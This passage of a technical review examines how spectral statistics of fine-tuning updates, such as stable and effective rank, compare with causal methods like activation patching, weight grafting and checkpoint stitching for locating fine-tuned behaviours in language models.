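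*Spectral Unforgetting* also compares the methods on two of the fine-tunes when each leaves the update at about half its original norm. Its overall score is higher when a method recovers lost performance, keeps gains and avoids new damage. On Qwen trained to resolve pronouns, the spectral cutoff scored 81.5 and uniform halving scored 67.5. On Llama trained on medical questions, the scores were 90.4 and 72.8.

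The Qwen results show where the advantage came from:

| Benchmark | Effect of fine-tuning | Spectral cutoff | Uniform halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande (pronouns) | training task | 89.3 | 85.7 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | gain | 87.1 | 60.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | gain | 79.8 | 72.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | gain | 38.3 | 35.5 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | loss | 90.3 | 91.1 |
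| ARC-Challenge (science) | loss | 75.3 | 81.7 |

Keeping only the strongest directions preserved more of what the model had gained than halving the whole update did, but restored less of what it had lost. Closeness to the fine-tuned weights cannot explain this, because truncating an update to half its norm leaves the weights further from the fine-tuned ones (87 per cent of the update's original norm) than halving does (50 per cent). This is the best evidence here that strong directions can carry more of a fine-tune's benefits than their size alone would suggest.

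The size-matched test covered only two fine-tunes, and the Llama one had done only mild damage. Matching sizes also meant moving the cutoff away from its theoretical value, which would have kept 31 per cent of the norm in Qwen and 19 per cent in Llama. The main experiment did not match sizes and used a different score, which balances old and new abilities. There, the cutoff scored higher than uniform halving in six of seven Qwen fine-tunes, but halving scored higher in four of seven Llama fine-tunes, with two ties.

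### Timber and the last one per cent

Another method, *Timber* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), sets its cutoff by effective rank. Wu, Yang and colleagues first compared the effective rank of whole weight matrices before and after post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, and found that it hardly changed. In layer 4 of Qwen3-14B, for example, the key matrix had an effective rank of 935 both times. They took this as evidence that post-training is superficial, that it mostly draws out abilities the base model already has.

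*GRRR* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both barely change the singular values, even when they produce models that function differently. In Qwen3-0.6B, Altaf found that post-training changed the effective rank of the weights by 0.13 per cent, while random noise that ruined the model changed it by 0.50 per cent. A nearly constant effective rank therefore cannot be used to tell whether a change is superficial or destructive.

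Timber edits the weight update by keeping its strongest directions at full strength and multiplying the remaining singular values by a factor such as 0.2. The number of directions it keeps is set by the update's effective rank. This moves the model partway back to the base model, which Wu and colleagues expected to make answers more varied without making them less accurate.

Wu and colleagues tested seven Llama and Qwen models on five benchmarks, and the average score rose in all seven, by between 0.4 and 1.7 points. They tried four factors per model, including complete removal of the tail, and 27 of the 28 resulting averages were higher than the unedited model's. This consistency is evidence for Timber, but it is weaker than 27 independent successes would be, because all four edits of a model are compared with the same baseline score. If that score happened to be low, all four would look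 like improvements. They also sampled hundreds of answers per question from Qwen3-0.6B in its thinking mode, where it reasons at length before answering. Timber increased the chance that at least one answer was right, and the advantage grew with the number of answers.

The difficulty is that the edit changes the update very little. Effective rank gives weak directions considerable weight, so in Qwen3-0.6B the cutoff keeps 83 per cent of the directions and 98.9 per cent of the energy. Multiplying the remaining directions by 0.2 leaves the update with √(0.989 + 0.04 × 0.011), or 99.5 per cent, of its original norm.

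Altaf tested Timber on this model with all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and eight answers per problem. One alternative edit halved everything beyond the stable rank. Another scaled the whole update by an average factor of 0.75, which gave it the same norm as the stable-rank edit. In the table, "one answer" is average accuracy, and "eight answers" is the share of problems with at least one correct answer out of eight.

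| Edit | Energy left at full strength | One answer | Eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 62.3% | 85.1% |
| Timber, tail × 0.2 | 98.9% | 62.3% | 85.3% |
| Timber, tail × 0.5 | 98.9% | 63.1% | 85.9% |
| Stable-rank cutoff, tail × 0.5 | 41.4% | 62.9% | 86.9% |
| Whole update × 0.75 | 0% | 65.8% | 87.8% |

Neither version of Timber had a measurable effect. Uniform scaling raised accuracy by 3.4 points (95 per cent interval 2.4 to 4.5). It did better than the stable-rank edit of the same size, so protecting the strongest directions did not help on this benchmark.

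Wu and colleagues also tried uniform scaling on Llama-3.2-1B and concluded that it was fragile. A factor of 0.95 helped slightly, but smaller factors quickly made the model worse than it was without scaling. Even 0.95 reduces the update's norm by 5 per cent, about ten times as much as Timber does in Qwen3-0.6B, so a fair comparison would need a factor of about 0.995. Altaf tested a matched factor on 300 problems and found no clear effect, though storing the weights in bf16 erased 88 per cent of the change.

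Uniform scaling does not generally improve accuracy either. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, the same scaling lowered average accuracy in Altaf's tests by 3.1 points, although the interval just included zero. Wu and colleagues had reported that Timber's largest gain for Qwen3-0.6B was on this benchmark, where accuracy rose from 23.7 to 28.8 per cent. In Altaf's tests, the unedited model scored 25.9 per cent and the Timber versions scored 26.4 to 26.9, a difference well within the margin of error.

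Altaf's replication differed from the original test in its prompts, its method of extracting answers, and its limit on answer length, which was 2,048 tokens instead of 8,192. Doubling the limit made no difference, but Altaf did not test the thinking mode or the other six models. The results rule out a gain of five points on GPQA under Altaf's settings, but not a gain of one to three. Timber may help in some settings, but so far there is no good evidence that the effective-rank cutoff is the reason.

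### Small singular values of the whole matrix

The idea that weak directions are dispensable is older than these studies of updates. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) introduced LASER, which removes the weaker singular directions of selected weight matrices in a trained model, and found that this often improved performance. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) reports that the gains came mainly from MLP matrices in fairly deep layers, and that the best setting often kept less than a fifth of the directions. Where LASER helped, the full model had often predicted a generic word, and the truncated model gave the right answer.

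Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, found that removing the smallest singular values of a model's weights could seem harmless before fine-tuning, but removing them afterwards significantly lowered performance on the task. They concluded that fine-tuning refines the model mainly in these weak directions, and warned that pruning an aligned model this way might undo its alignment. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) reports nearly the opposite, that fine-tuning mostly amplifies the largest singular values and reorients their directions. Which directions fine-tuning changes most may therefore differ between models and tasks.

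Neither result shows whether the tail of an update matters, because a weak direction of the whole matrix can be a strong direction of the update. Suppose the original matrix is diag(100, 1) and fine-tuning adds diag(0, 2), giving diag(100, 3). The update has only one direction, which is the weakest direction of the fine-tuned matrix. Removing the fine-tuned matrix's smaller singular value therefore deletes everything the model learned, even though truncating the update to rank one would leave it unchanged. Staats and colleagues' finding is thus compatible with a behaviour that lies in the update's strongest singular direction.

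The update's own singular directions may also be the wrong ones to sort by. *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging* reports that the part of reinforcement-learning updates that improves reasoning lies largely in the space defined by the base model's singular directions. An analyst could use that space to decide which parts of the update to keep, instead of ranking the update's directions by strength.

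### When concentration matters for behaviour

A low stable rank becomes evidence about a behaviour when the strongest directions reproduce that behaviour better than the whole update scaled down to the same norm. Removing those directions should also weaken the behaviour more than removing the same amount of energy from the update's other directions. If other things the model learned change just as much, the strongest directions matter to the fine-tune as a whole and are weak evidence about this behaviour in particular.

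Suppose one direction holds 60 per cent of the energy of the harbour model's layer 4 update. Keeping only that direction leaves 77 per cent of the update's norm, so the truncated update should be compared with the full update scaled by 0.77. If the truncated update still produces rhymes and the scaled one doesn't, the direction contributes more to the behaviour than its size explains. If both produce rhymes, the test should be repeated with smaller updates, because many behaviours persist when an update is moderately shrunk.

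The strongest singular directions seem most likely to carry the behaviour when a model has been fine-tuned narrowly on consistent data. The size-matched success in *Spectral Unforgetting* came from models trained on a single task, whereas Altaf's negative result came from the broad post-training of a general assistant. The two experiments also differ in model, benchmark and type of edit, so this is only a hypothesis.

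Most of these experiments truncated every layer at once, so they don't show which layers matter. Sun and Troitskii also truncated parts of the network separately. On CivilComments, truncating only the MLP updates, or only the second half of the layers, produced much of the improvement in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, but no single part did in the 7-billion-parameter model. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, the Qwen model trained on pronouns scored 89.2 per cent on GSM8K when only the MLP updates were truncated and 58.5 per cent when only the attention updates were. But the MLP edit left 63 per cent of the whole update's norm and the attention edit left 97 per cent, so the size of the remaining update could also explain this difference.

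## How do causal methods locate a fine-tuned behaviour?

To find out which layers matter for a behaviour, researchers change only one part of the network and measure the behaviour again. They can change either an internal signal or a set of weights, and the two kinds of test often identify different layers.

### Activation patching

Activation patching changes a signal. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find where the model handles the landmark, a researcher would:

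1. run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations;
2. run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one MLP, with the saved one;
3. measure how far the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris";
4. repeat this for every MLP.

The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so the test finds only components that respond to that difference. If the saved activations came from the Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead, the test would show where the model represents the language.

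Researchers can test whether activations are sufficient for a behaviour by copying them from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether they are necessary. To study fine-tuning, researchers can also run the same prompt through the original and fine-tuned models and copy activations from the fine-tuned model into the original.

A successful patch doesn't show that the patched component produces the behaviour on its own. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model in which an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron detects the combination and makes the model predict "Prize". Copying the neuron's activation into a run on random words restores the prediction, because that activation already includes the head's contribution.

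Overwriting the residual stream at one layer also replaces everything that earlier layers put there. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is a serious weakness if the aim is to locate what fine-tuning changed, because the test cannot distinguish a layer that retrieves new information from one that passes it on. Swapping a layer's weights avoids this problem by changing only that layer's computation and leaving its input as usual.

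### Recovery and necessity

Retention keeps only a selected part of the update, and reversion undoes only that part. Liao and colleagues give a formula for each. If A₀ is the original model's accuracy and A₁ the fine-tuned model's, then

recovery = (A_keep − A₀) / (A₁ − A₀)

necessity = A₁ − A_undo

where A_keep is the accuracy with only the selected part of the update, and A_undo the accuracy with everything except that part. Suppose fine-tuning raises accuracy from 20 to 80 per cent. If keeping only the update in layer 4 gives 50 per cent, its recovery is half of the gain. If undoing only that update gives 65 per cent, its necessity is 15 points, or a quarter of the gain.

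The two measures are related because undoing one part of the update is the same as keeping all the others. A part's necessity divided by the gain therefore equals one minus the recovery of the rest of the update. In the example, the layers other than layer 4 recover three quarters of the gain, so layer 4's necessity is a quarter of the gain.

The two measures agree only if the effects of the parts add up. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two cases in which they don't, by analogy with the AND and OR gates of electronics. Suppose an update has only two parts, A and B:

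| How A and B produce the behaviour | Recovery from A alone | Share of gain lost by undoing A |
|---|---|---|
| Each contributes half | 50% | 50% |
| Only together (AND) | 0% | 100% |
| Either is enough (OR) | 100% | 0% |

Testing only for recovery would miss both parts in the AND case, and testing only for necessity would miss both in the OR case. A and B have identical roles in all three cases, so no test could show that the behaviour lives in one more than in the other.

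### Attention and MLP updates in CLIP

Besides financial charts, Liao and colleagues fine-tuned the image-text model CLIP on satellite images, flowers and aircraft, and repeated the flower task with a smaller CLIP model. Each time, they measured both quantities for the updates to the attention value and output matrices (VO) and to the MLPs.

| Task | Accuracy before and after | VO recovery | Points lost without VO update | MLP recovery | Points lost without MLP update |
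|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial charts | 13.6% to 98.5% | 81% | 0.0 | 99% | 1.4 |
| Satellite images | 47.0% to 97.7% | 87% | 1.0 | 96% | 2.4 |
| Flowers | 78.7% to 99.0% | 55% | 1.5 | 86% | 5.0 |
| Flowers, smaller model | 69.7% to 97.4% | 44% | 3.0 | 81% | 12.4 |
| Aircraft | 31.1% to 74.3% | 43% | 6.1 | 68% | 12.7 |

The chart result is close to the OR case, since the VO update recovers most of the gain but undoing it loses none. Liao and colleagues had predicted that the VO update would recover at most a quarter of the gain, but it recovered more than that on every task.

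The overlap between the errors that the two updates correct depends on the task. Of the chart images that the original model got wrong, it got 79 per cent right both with the VO update alone and with the MLP update alone. For aircraft images, the figure was 25 per cent.

Even a high recovery can be weak evidence of location. As a control, Liao and colleagues kept a random selection of weight changes in each layer, equal in number to the VO weights, or about a sixth of the weights in the layer's matrices. If the effects of the changes simply added up, this selection would recover about a sixth of the improvement. On charts it recovered 55 to 56 per cent of the improvement in the model's loss, against 75 per cent for the VO weights. The VO weights did better than all ten random selections on every task, so the choice of weights matters. But the selections matched the VO weights in number, not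 in the norm of the changes, so part of the advantage could come from larger changes in the VO weights.

The choice of metric also affects the result. Undoing the VO update on charts left accuracy unchanged but reduced the margin between the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer from 7.6 to 6.1. The update had made the model more confident in answers it would have got right anyway. Across the five settings, the VO update recovered 43 to 87 per cent of the gain in accuracy but only 23 to 28 per cent of the gain in margin.

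### Weight Patching and the source of a signal

Accuracy is a poor measure for behaviours that unfold over a long reply, such as following an instruction, so Sun and colleagues measured an internal signal instead. They ran instruction-tuned Llama models on prompts with and without an instruction, such as to write in capital letters, and averaged the difference in the residual stream at one layer and position. This gave a direction associated with following the instruction. Adding it to the base model's activations restored some of the behaviour, which is evidence that the direction contributes to it.

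The score F is the similarity between a model's internal state at that point and this direction. To patch an attention head, Sun and colleagues copied its query and output weights into the base model, and to patch a neuron, its weights in the gate, up and down matrices. The component's effect is the average over prompts of

(F_patched − F_base) / (F_tuned − F_base).

This is the recovery formula with the signal in place of accuracy.

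Testing every neuron in the 13-billion-parameter model this way takes about 20 days. Sun and colleagues instead estimated the effects from the gradient inner product in 28 seconds. The estimate found about two thirds of the 20 most important heads in each model. It found 80 per cent of the 1,000 most important neurons in the 3-billion-parameter model but only 49 per cent in the largest model, so it is better for listing candidates than for producing a final ranking.

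Sun and colleagues compared Weight Patching with activation patching, using the same signal as the target. For the capital-letters task in the smallest model, activation patching mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while Weight Patching mostly picked out neurons in shallow layers. Disabling a few of the heads badly damaged performance, and disabling the shallow neurons also damaged it. Restoring the heads alone in the base model did little, but restoring the neurons brought back much more of the behaviour. These results are the main evidence for their view that shallow weights supply the signal and middle-layer heads route it.

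They also traced which earlier neurons supplied input to the most important heads. In the smallest model, these neurons overlapped with the ones from Weight Patching by 35 per cent on average. This gives their account some support, although some overlap is likely because both lists use the same weight changes. The evidence is also narrow, because only six of the instruction types in their benchmark gave a direction strong enough to use, and much of the detailed analysis concerns capital letters.

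If this account is right, the two methods give different results because they measure different things. In the harbour model, activation patching could likewise identify layer 12 and Weight Patching layer 4.

### Dynamic weight grafting

A weight matrix processes every token in a prompt, so ordinary grafting cannot show at which tokens the matrix's update matters. Nief and colleagues solved this by using the fine-tuned weights at some tokens and the original weights at the others.

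Researchers fine-tuned four language models on 1,000 synthetic facts about which actors appeared together in which films. They then gave each model a headline that named one actor and checked whether the co-star's name was among its five most likely next tokens. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer nearly restored the accuracy of the fully fine-tuned model. Using them everywhere except those two places gave almost zero accuracy.

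Nief and colleagues infer that fine-tuning created two routes to the answer. In the first, the model adds the new information to the residual stream when it processes the actor's name. In the second, it retrieves the information just before it answers. Some models needed both routes for some sentences, but in other cases one was enough.

To find out which matrices retrieve the learned facts, Nief and colleagues trained another version of each model on the same kinds of sentence, but with the two actors always in the opposite order. Language models that learn a fact in one order usually can't reproduce it in the other, so this version had learned the format of the task but couldn't give the answers. In Gemma and Llama 3, the researchers supplied most of the missing ability by grafting in the first version's attention output matrices and MLPs from the last quarter of the layers, at the last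 token only.

The second route was much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, the two older models. Both routes were also weaker when Nief and colleagues trained Gemma on Wikipedia articles about 20 real films, although using the fine-tuned weights at both places still restored nearly all the accuracy. We could not detect this pattern from any statistic of ΔW, because ΔW is the same matrix at every token.

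### Stitching two checkpoints together

Stitching joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. It works without retraining if the checkpoints are similar enough for the upper layers to use the lower layers' outputs. A researcher can move the boundary through the network, test for the behaviour at each position, and repeat the test with the checkpoints swapped.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used stitching to study why fine-tuning made language models worse at recognising AI-written text. The paper measures recognition with d′, which is zero if the model's answers don't separate human from AI texts, and negative if they rank them the wrong way round. In Apertus, an open model with 32 layers, fine-tuning lowered d′ on textbook summaries from 0.43 to −0.04.

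| Layers 1–8 | Layers 9–32 | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 |
| Original | Fine-tuned | 0.59 |
| Fine-tuned | Original | −0.50 |

Undoing the update in the first eight layers removed the damage, and keeping only that update reproduced it, so the early layers pass both tests. But both hybrids fall outside the range of the two real models. By the recovery formula, the first eight layers account for 198 per cent of the change. When Laubrock took only the first layer from the fine-tuned model, d′ rose to 0.73, although fine-tuning as a whole had lowered it.

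No one trained the hybrids as whole models, so their layers may receive inputs unlike any they received in training. To check whether stitching itself caused the results, Laubrock tested how well the same hybrids judged the truth of factual statements, a task that fine-tuning had hardly affected. Every Apertus hybrid scored within 0.02 of the range between the two real models. Laubrock notes that this doesn't rule out stitching as the cause, because the models judged facts well but textbook summaries at close to chance, where a small disturbance can easily reorder the answers.

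Laubrock then patched activations between the same two checkpoints. At layer 16, exchanging the activations at the text tokens had almost no effect, while exchanging those at the question that followed transferred the whole difference. So the weight changes that mattered were in the first eight layers, but halfway through the network their effect was in how the model processed the question. As in Sun and colleagues' study, which used a different kind of task, weights and activations gave different locations.

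The location can also move during training. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) stitched original speech-recognition models to checkpoints from the first few steps of fine-tuning, when accuracy briefly collapsed. The depth at which the original and fine-tuned layers were least compatible varied between models and from one checkpoint to the next.

A change in the later layers may work only with the input that the fine-tuned earlier layers provide, so results for later layers need particular care. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) recommends testing the fine-tuned late layers twice, once on top of the original early layers and once on top of the fine-tuned ones. If the two results differ greatly, the effect depends on the early and late changes together.

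### Does finding a behaviour show where to change it?

Researchers often check a proposed location by editing the model there and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Hase and colleagues cast doubt on this check in 2023. They found that tracing a fact through GPT-J's activations gave almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. At layer 6, the default for their main editing method, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing had placed there (a correlation of −0.13).

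Tracing may have had little left to predict with the main editing method, which achieved at least 96 per cent of the largest possible change at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. They also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer explained much less of the variation in these tests, 58.5 per cent on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer to a garbled prompt, which is almost exactly what tracing does.

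Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Editing a different layer can then override what those layers contribute. On this view, tracing correctly shows where a model carries a fact while it runs, but not where an edit would work.

Wang and Veitch showed that a poor edit can make a location look special. They first used a simple edit that pushed activations along the average difference between truthful and untruthful answers. It worked far better at 16 heads chosen by classifiers than at random heads, but that advantage largely disappeared once they optimised the edits. The classifiers and the simple edit relied on the same activations, so the edit was bound to work best where the classifiers did.

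Much of this evidence concerns single facts. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that researchers favour them because they are easy to edit and score, and that other kinds of learning may follow different patterns. Knowing where an ability is located does seem to help in removing it. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling selected attention heads can remove particular capabilities. This is compatible with Hase and colleagues' result, because a head can be necessary for an existing ability without being the best place to add a new ability.

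A location found before fine-tuning may also be out of date afterwards. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly measured which connections between components mattered for a task while fine-tuning two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The important connections shifted substantially, even for tasks the models could already do, and shifted more in attention than in the MLPs. Chen and colleagues argue that methods which locate first and train afterwards have looked successful mainly because researchers tested them on factual knowledge, which depends more on the stable MLPs.

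### Why there is no single true location

Layers often overlap in their contributions to a behaviour, so their separate effects can sum to more than their combined effect. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) compares checkpoints that respond differently to biasing cues in a prompt, and swaps their attention patterns layer by layer. In the Tulu models, swapping a band of middle layers transferred 72 to 73 per cent of the difference, swapping one other layer transferred 64 to 68 per cent, and swapping both transferred 88 to 89 per cent. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) gives the same warning about swapping blocks of weights, since two blocks can each reproduce most of a fix.

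Such tests can still rule out much of a network. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, twenty random sets of six layers from outside the important region each transferred less than 30 per cent. The region as a whole matters, even though there is no unique way to divide the effect among its layers.

Networks can also compensate for damage while they run. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables the head that normally does a job. In one study, the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the loss, so the disabled head appeared less than a third as important as it was.

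The choice of prompts can also change where a behaviour appears to be located. In Laubrock's experiments on textbook summaries, the first eight fine-tuned layers of Apertus were enough to reproduce the damage. On short chat messages, those eight layers had little effect, and it took sixteen to reproduce the damage. Only the texts differed between the two tests. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the metric or the way prompts were corrupted could also lead to different conclusions about which components matter.

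Testing more combinations of layers would help with overlap and compensation, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Testing each layer of a 32-layer model twice, once keeping only its update and once undoing only its update, takes 64 hybrids. Those tests could have missed the backdoor's location in Khilar's model, where no block of four layers was necessary but the first eight together were. There are 10.5 million ways to choose eight layers out of 32, so researchers usually test only neighbouring layers or groups they already suspect.

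Causal tests are still a better standard than any statistic of the weights, because they run the model and measure the behaviour. The location they give depends on the behaviour, the prompts, the metric and the state of the rest of the network. A spectral profile of the harbour model should therefore be compared with two rankings of its layers, one by how much rhyming each layer's update restores when applied alone and one by how much is lost when that update is removed. If the rankings disagree, the profile cannot match both, and an analyst has to decide whether the aim is to reproduce the rhyming or to remove it.

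## Do spectral statistics and causal tests pick the same layers?

To compare a layer profile with causal tests, we need a score for how well two rankings of the same layers agree. It is easy to read too much into such a score, because neighbouring layers tend to have similar values.

### Scoring the agreement

Spearman's rank correlation is the usual way to compare the two rankings of layers. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average if they are unrelated. For n layers without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a layer's two ranks. If 32 layers were independent of one another, unrelated rankings would give a correlation beyond ±0.35 one time in twenty.

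Layers are not independent, though, because a layer with a large update usually sits next to others with large updates, and causal effects also cluster in neighbouring layers. A common way to approximate the effective number of layers is to multiply the actual number by (1 − ab) / (1 + ab), where a and b are the correlations between neighbouring layers in the two profiles. If both are 0.8, the 32 layers count as about 7 independent ones, and a correlation between the profiles would have to be nearly 0.8 to be surprising.

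Spectral and causal profiles that both rise towards the output will correlate strongly whatever causes the rise, and Billa's experiments showed that ordinary training produces such a rise by default. One check is to correlate the causal ranking with the spectral profile of an unrelated fine-tune of the same model. If that correlation is just as high, the original correlation is not evidence about the behaviour.

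An auditor who can inspect only a few layers may care more about the top of each ranking. Two random sets of 5 layers out of 32 share 0.8 layers on average (5 × 5 / 32) and share three or more 1.8 per cent of the time. But top layers tend to be neighbours. If each set is instead a block of five consecutive layers at a random depth, the average overlap hardly changes, but the chance of sharing three or more rises to 17 per cent.

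Researchers can also transplant the layers that a statistic picks and check whether they carry more of the behaviour than the same number of layers chosen another way. This needs far fewer hybrid models than a full causal ranking, but it tests only the layers the statistic ranks highest.

### A flat profile and an uneven effect

The clearest mismatch comes from reinforcement learning on competitive programming. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same starting weights. One copy was rewarded for passing tests with small inputs, which slow programs could often do. The other had to pass every test to earn its reward. The two solved about the same share of hard problems, but the first ran out of time or memory more often, and the second gave more wrong answers.

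Zheng and colleagues subtracted one model's weights from the other's. With 64 layers, an even spread would give each layer 1.56 per cent of the energy. They number layers from 0, and found that layers 2 to 63 were all close to that figure, with layers 24 to 36 slightly above it. Layers 0 and 1 were well below it.

They then stitched the two models together at several depths, in both directions, and counted how often the hybrids ran out of time. They also swapped two blocks from the middle of the network. Every hybrid still solved between 32.8 and 37.4 per cent of the problems, so the stitching did not break the model.

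| Layers | Share of energy | Share of the difference in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | just under a quarter | almost none |
| 16–23 and 32–47 | slightly over three eighths | about half |
| 24–31 | slightly over an eighth | about half |
| 48–63 | about a quarter | almost none |

Replacing the first or last sixteen layers changed the number of timeouts by fewer than six. Swapping layers 16 to 47 reproduced the whole difference, or slightly more. Someone using the energy profile to locate the behaviour would have wrongly concluded that it was spread evenly through the network, including the half of the layers that had little effect.

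Zheng and colleagues call this a dissociation, which is accurate for the values of the two profiles but less clearly so for the order of the layers. The mild excess of energy in layers 24 to 36 covers the eight layers with the strongest effect, so ranking layers by energy might have roughly located them. This is weak evidence of agreement, because a run of 13 layers at a random depth would cover those eight about 12 per cent of the time (6 of 52 positions). It does show that a profile that looks flat can still have its small peak in the right region.

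The even spread may also come from chance differences between training runs. The two models were trained separately, so the difference between them isn't a fine-tuning update in the usual sense. Two runs with the same reward and different random seeds would also end with different weights, and those differences could appear in every layer without affecting how programs fail. Subtracting the weights of two such runs would give a good baseline for the profile.

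The singular values of the difference looked diffuse too. The ten strongest directions held between 10 and 19 per cent of the energy, and the strongest fifth never held more than 80 per cent. The difference was still far from noise, since the ten strongest directions in a 4,096 × 4,096 noise matrix would hold about 1 per cent. Zheng and colleagues averaged these spectra over layers for each kind of matrix, so their curves don't show whether the difference was more concentrated in layers 24 to 31.

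### Grafts at the peaks of weight change

If weight change were a good guide to where an ability is located, transplanting the layers that changed most should transfer more of the ability than transplanting other layers. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, made this comparison in six sets of models from the Ministral, Qwen and Llama families. Each set had a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a model trained for reasoning that shared the same architecture.

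Their own method chooses layers from activations. They ran the base and reasoning models on 87 mathematics problems and recorded activations at 11 points in every layer. They then calculated a coordinate for each layer from the similarities among these activations, using a technique neuroscientists use to arrange brain regions by how alike their connections are. The layers whose coordinates differed most between the two models formed a continuous span, between 15 and 35 per cent of the network.

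Lee and colleagues copied all the weights in that span from the reasoning model into the instruction-tuned model, without further training. They then did the same for an equally wide span around the peak of relative weight change, ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖. The table shows the resulting change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the 87 problems and two years of AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

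| Model (layers) | Span from activations | Change | Span from weight change | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B (26) | 16–24 | +8.3 | 0–8 | −7.4 |
| Qwen 7B (28) | 12–18 | +4.6 | 18–24 | −0.8 |
| Ministral 8B (34) | 25–31 | +3.6 | 1–7 | −5.5 |
| Llama 8B (32) | 15–22 | +1.9 | 21–28 | −0.8 |
| Qwen 14B (48) | 25–31 | +4.3 | 1–7 | −0.4 |
| Ministral 14B (40) | 16–21 | +2.2 | 0–5 | −2.9 |

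The span from activations did better in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark, by 7.1 points on average. The 18 results are not independent, because they reuse the same six pairs of spans. But if neither method were better, there would be only a 1 in 64 chance of the activation spans having the higher average in all six models.

The two methods also picked different layers. Their spans share 3 layers out of a possible 44, while random sets of the same sizes would share about 10. Lee and colleagues also report a median rank correlation of −0.014 between weight change and the movement of the activation coordinates over twelve comparisons. This correlation compares two ways of choosing layers, so it doesn't measure how weight change relates to the effect of a graft.

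Lee and colleagues also grafted a span from the exact middle of each network, and choosing the span by weight change worked no better than this. In Ministral 14B, the middle span was the same as the one chosen from activations. In the other five models, the middle span lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on average, while the weight-change span lowered it by 3.0. The weight-change span did better than the middle one in six comparisons and worse in nine.

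The test may understate how well weight change identifies the layers that matter for reasoning. Lee and colleagues measured weight change between the base model and the reasoning model, but the graft goes into the instruction-tuned model. It therefore changes the weights by the difference between the reasoning and instruction-tuned models, which may be largest in other layers. Four of the six spans chosen by weight change are also at the very start of the network, where a graft is especially risky because it alters the input to every later layer. Those early weights could be essential to the reasoning model and still do harm in another model.

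Choosing layers from activations worked better here than choosing them by weight change, but only with suitable prompts. When Lee and colleagues chose the span using AIME problems instead of the easier 87, the chosen span beat random spans on the same problems in three of six models for AIME 2024 and in only one for AIME 2025. They suggest that the method works best on inputs the model can already handle.

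Another of their experiments is closer to a standard retention test. They took checkpoints from the reasoning training of OLMo 3 7B, a 32-layer model, and copied seven consecutive layers at a time into the original base model. The base model solved 34.7 of the 87 problems on average. With layers 24 to 30 from the checkpoint at 8,000 steps, it solved 42.3, but with the same layers from the end of training, it solved only 12.3. The late layers had probably come to depend on changes in earlier layers, which the base model lacked. Measuring the size of the updates could not have revealed that the effect of these layers had reversed, because size doesn't indicate whether a change helps or hurts performance.

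At the end of training, layers 22 to 28 gave the best result of any position (44.7 problems) and layers 24 to 30 gave the worst, although the two spans share five layers. A smooth profile of weight change cannot reproduce this jump. A method that scores each layer separately and adds up the scores could do so only if the four layers that the spans don't share had very large effects of their own.

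### Energy and sufficiency in two medical models

Size can also mislead when researchers compare different kinds of matrix. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) compares two medical models, MedGemma-4B and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, with the general models they came from (Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B). On 1,810 multiple-choice medical questions, MedGemma scored 8.5 points higher than its general model, and HuatuoGPT scored 4.5 points higher. Adding the update in the language model's attention and MLP matrices to the general model recovered 97 per cent of the gain for MedGemma and 118 per cent for HuatuoGPT, so the HuatuoGPT hybrid scored slightly higher than the released model.

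In both cases the MLPs hold most of the update's energy and recover most of the gain on their own, so the weight statistic and the causal test seem to agree. As a control, the audit tests random parts of the update, ten with as many parameters as the MLPs and ten with as much energy, and averages the results for each set.

| | MedGemma | HuatuoGPT |
|---|---|---|
| MLP share of parameters | 83% | 87% |
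| MLP share of energy | 65% | 88% |
| Gain recovered by the MLP update alone | 70% | 102% |
| Gain recovered by random parts with as many parameters | 81% | 112% |
| Gain recovered by random parts with as much energy | 56% | 110% |
| Gain left after undoing the MLP update | 36% | 29% |
| Gain left after undoing the attention update | 70% | 76% |

In HuatuoGPT, random parts of the update did at least as well as the MLPs by either standard. The MLPs recovered the gain because they make up most of the update, and almost any selection of that size would have recovered it too.

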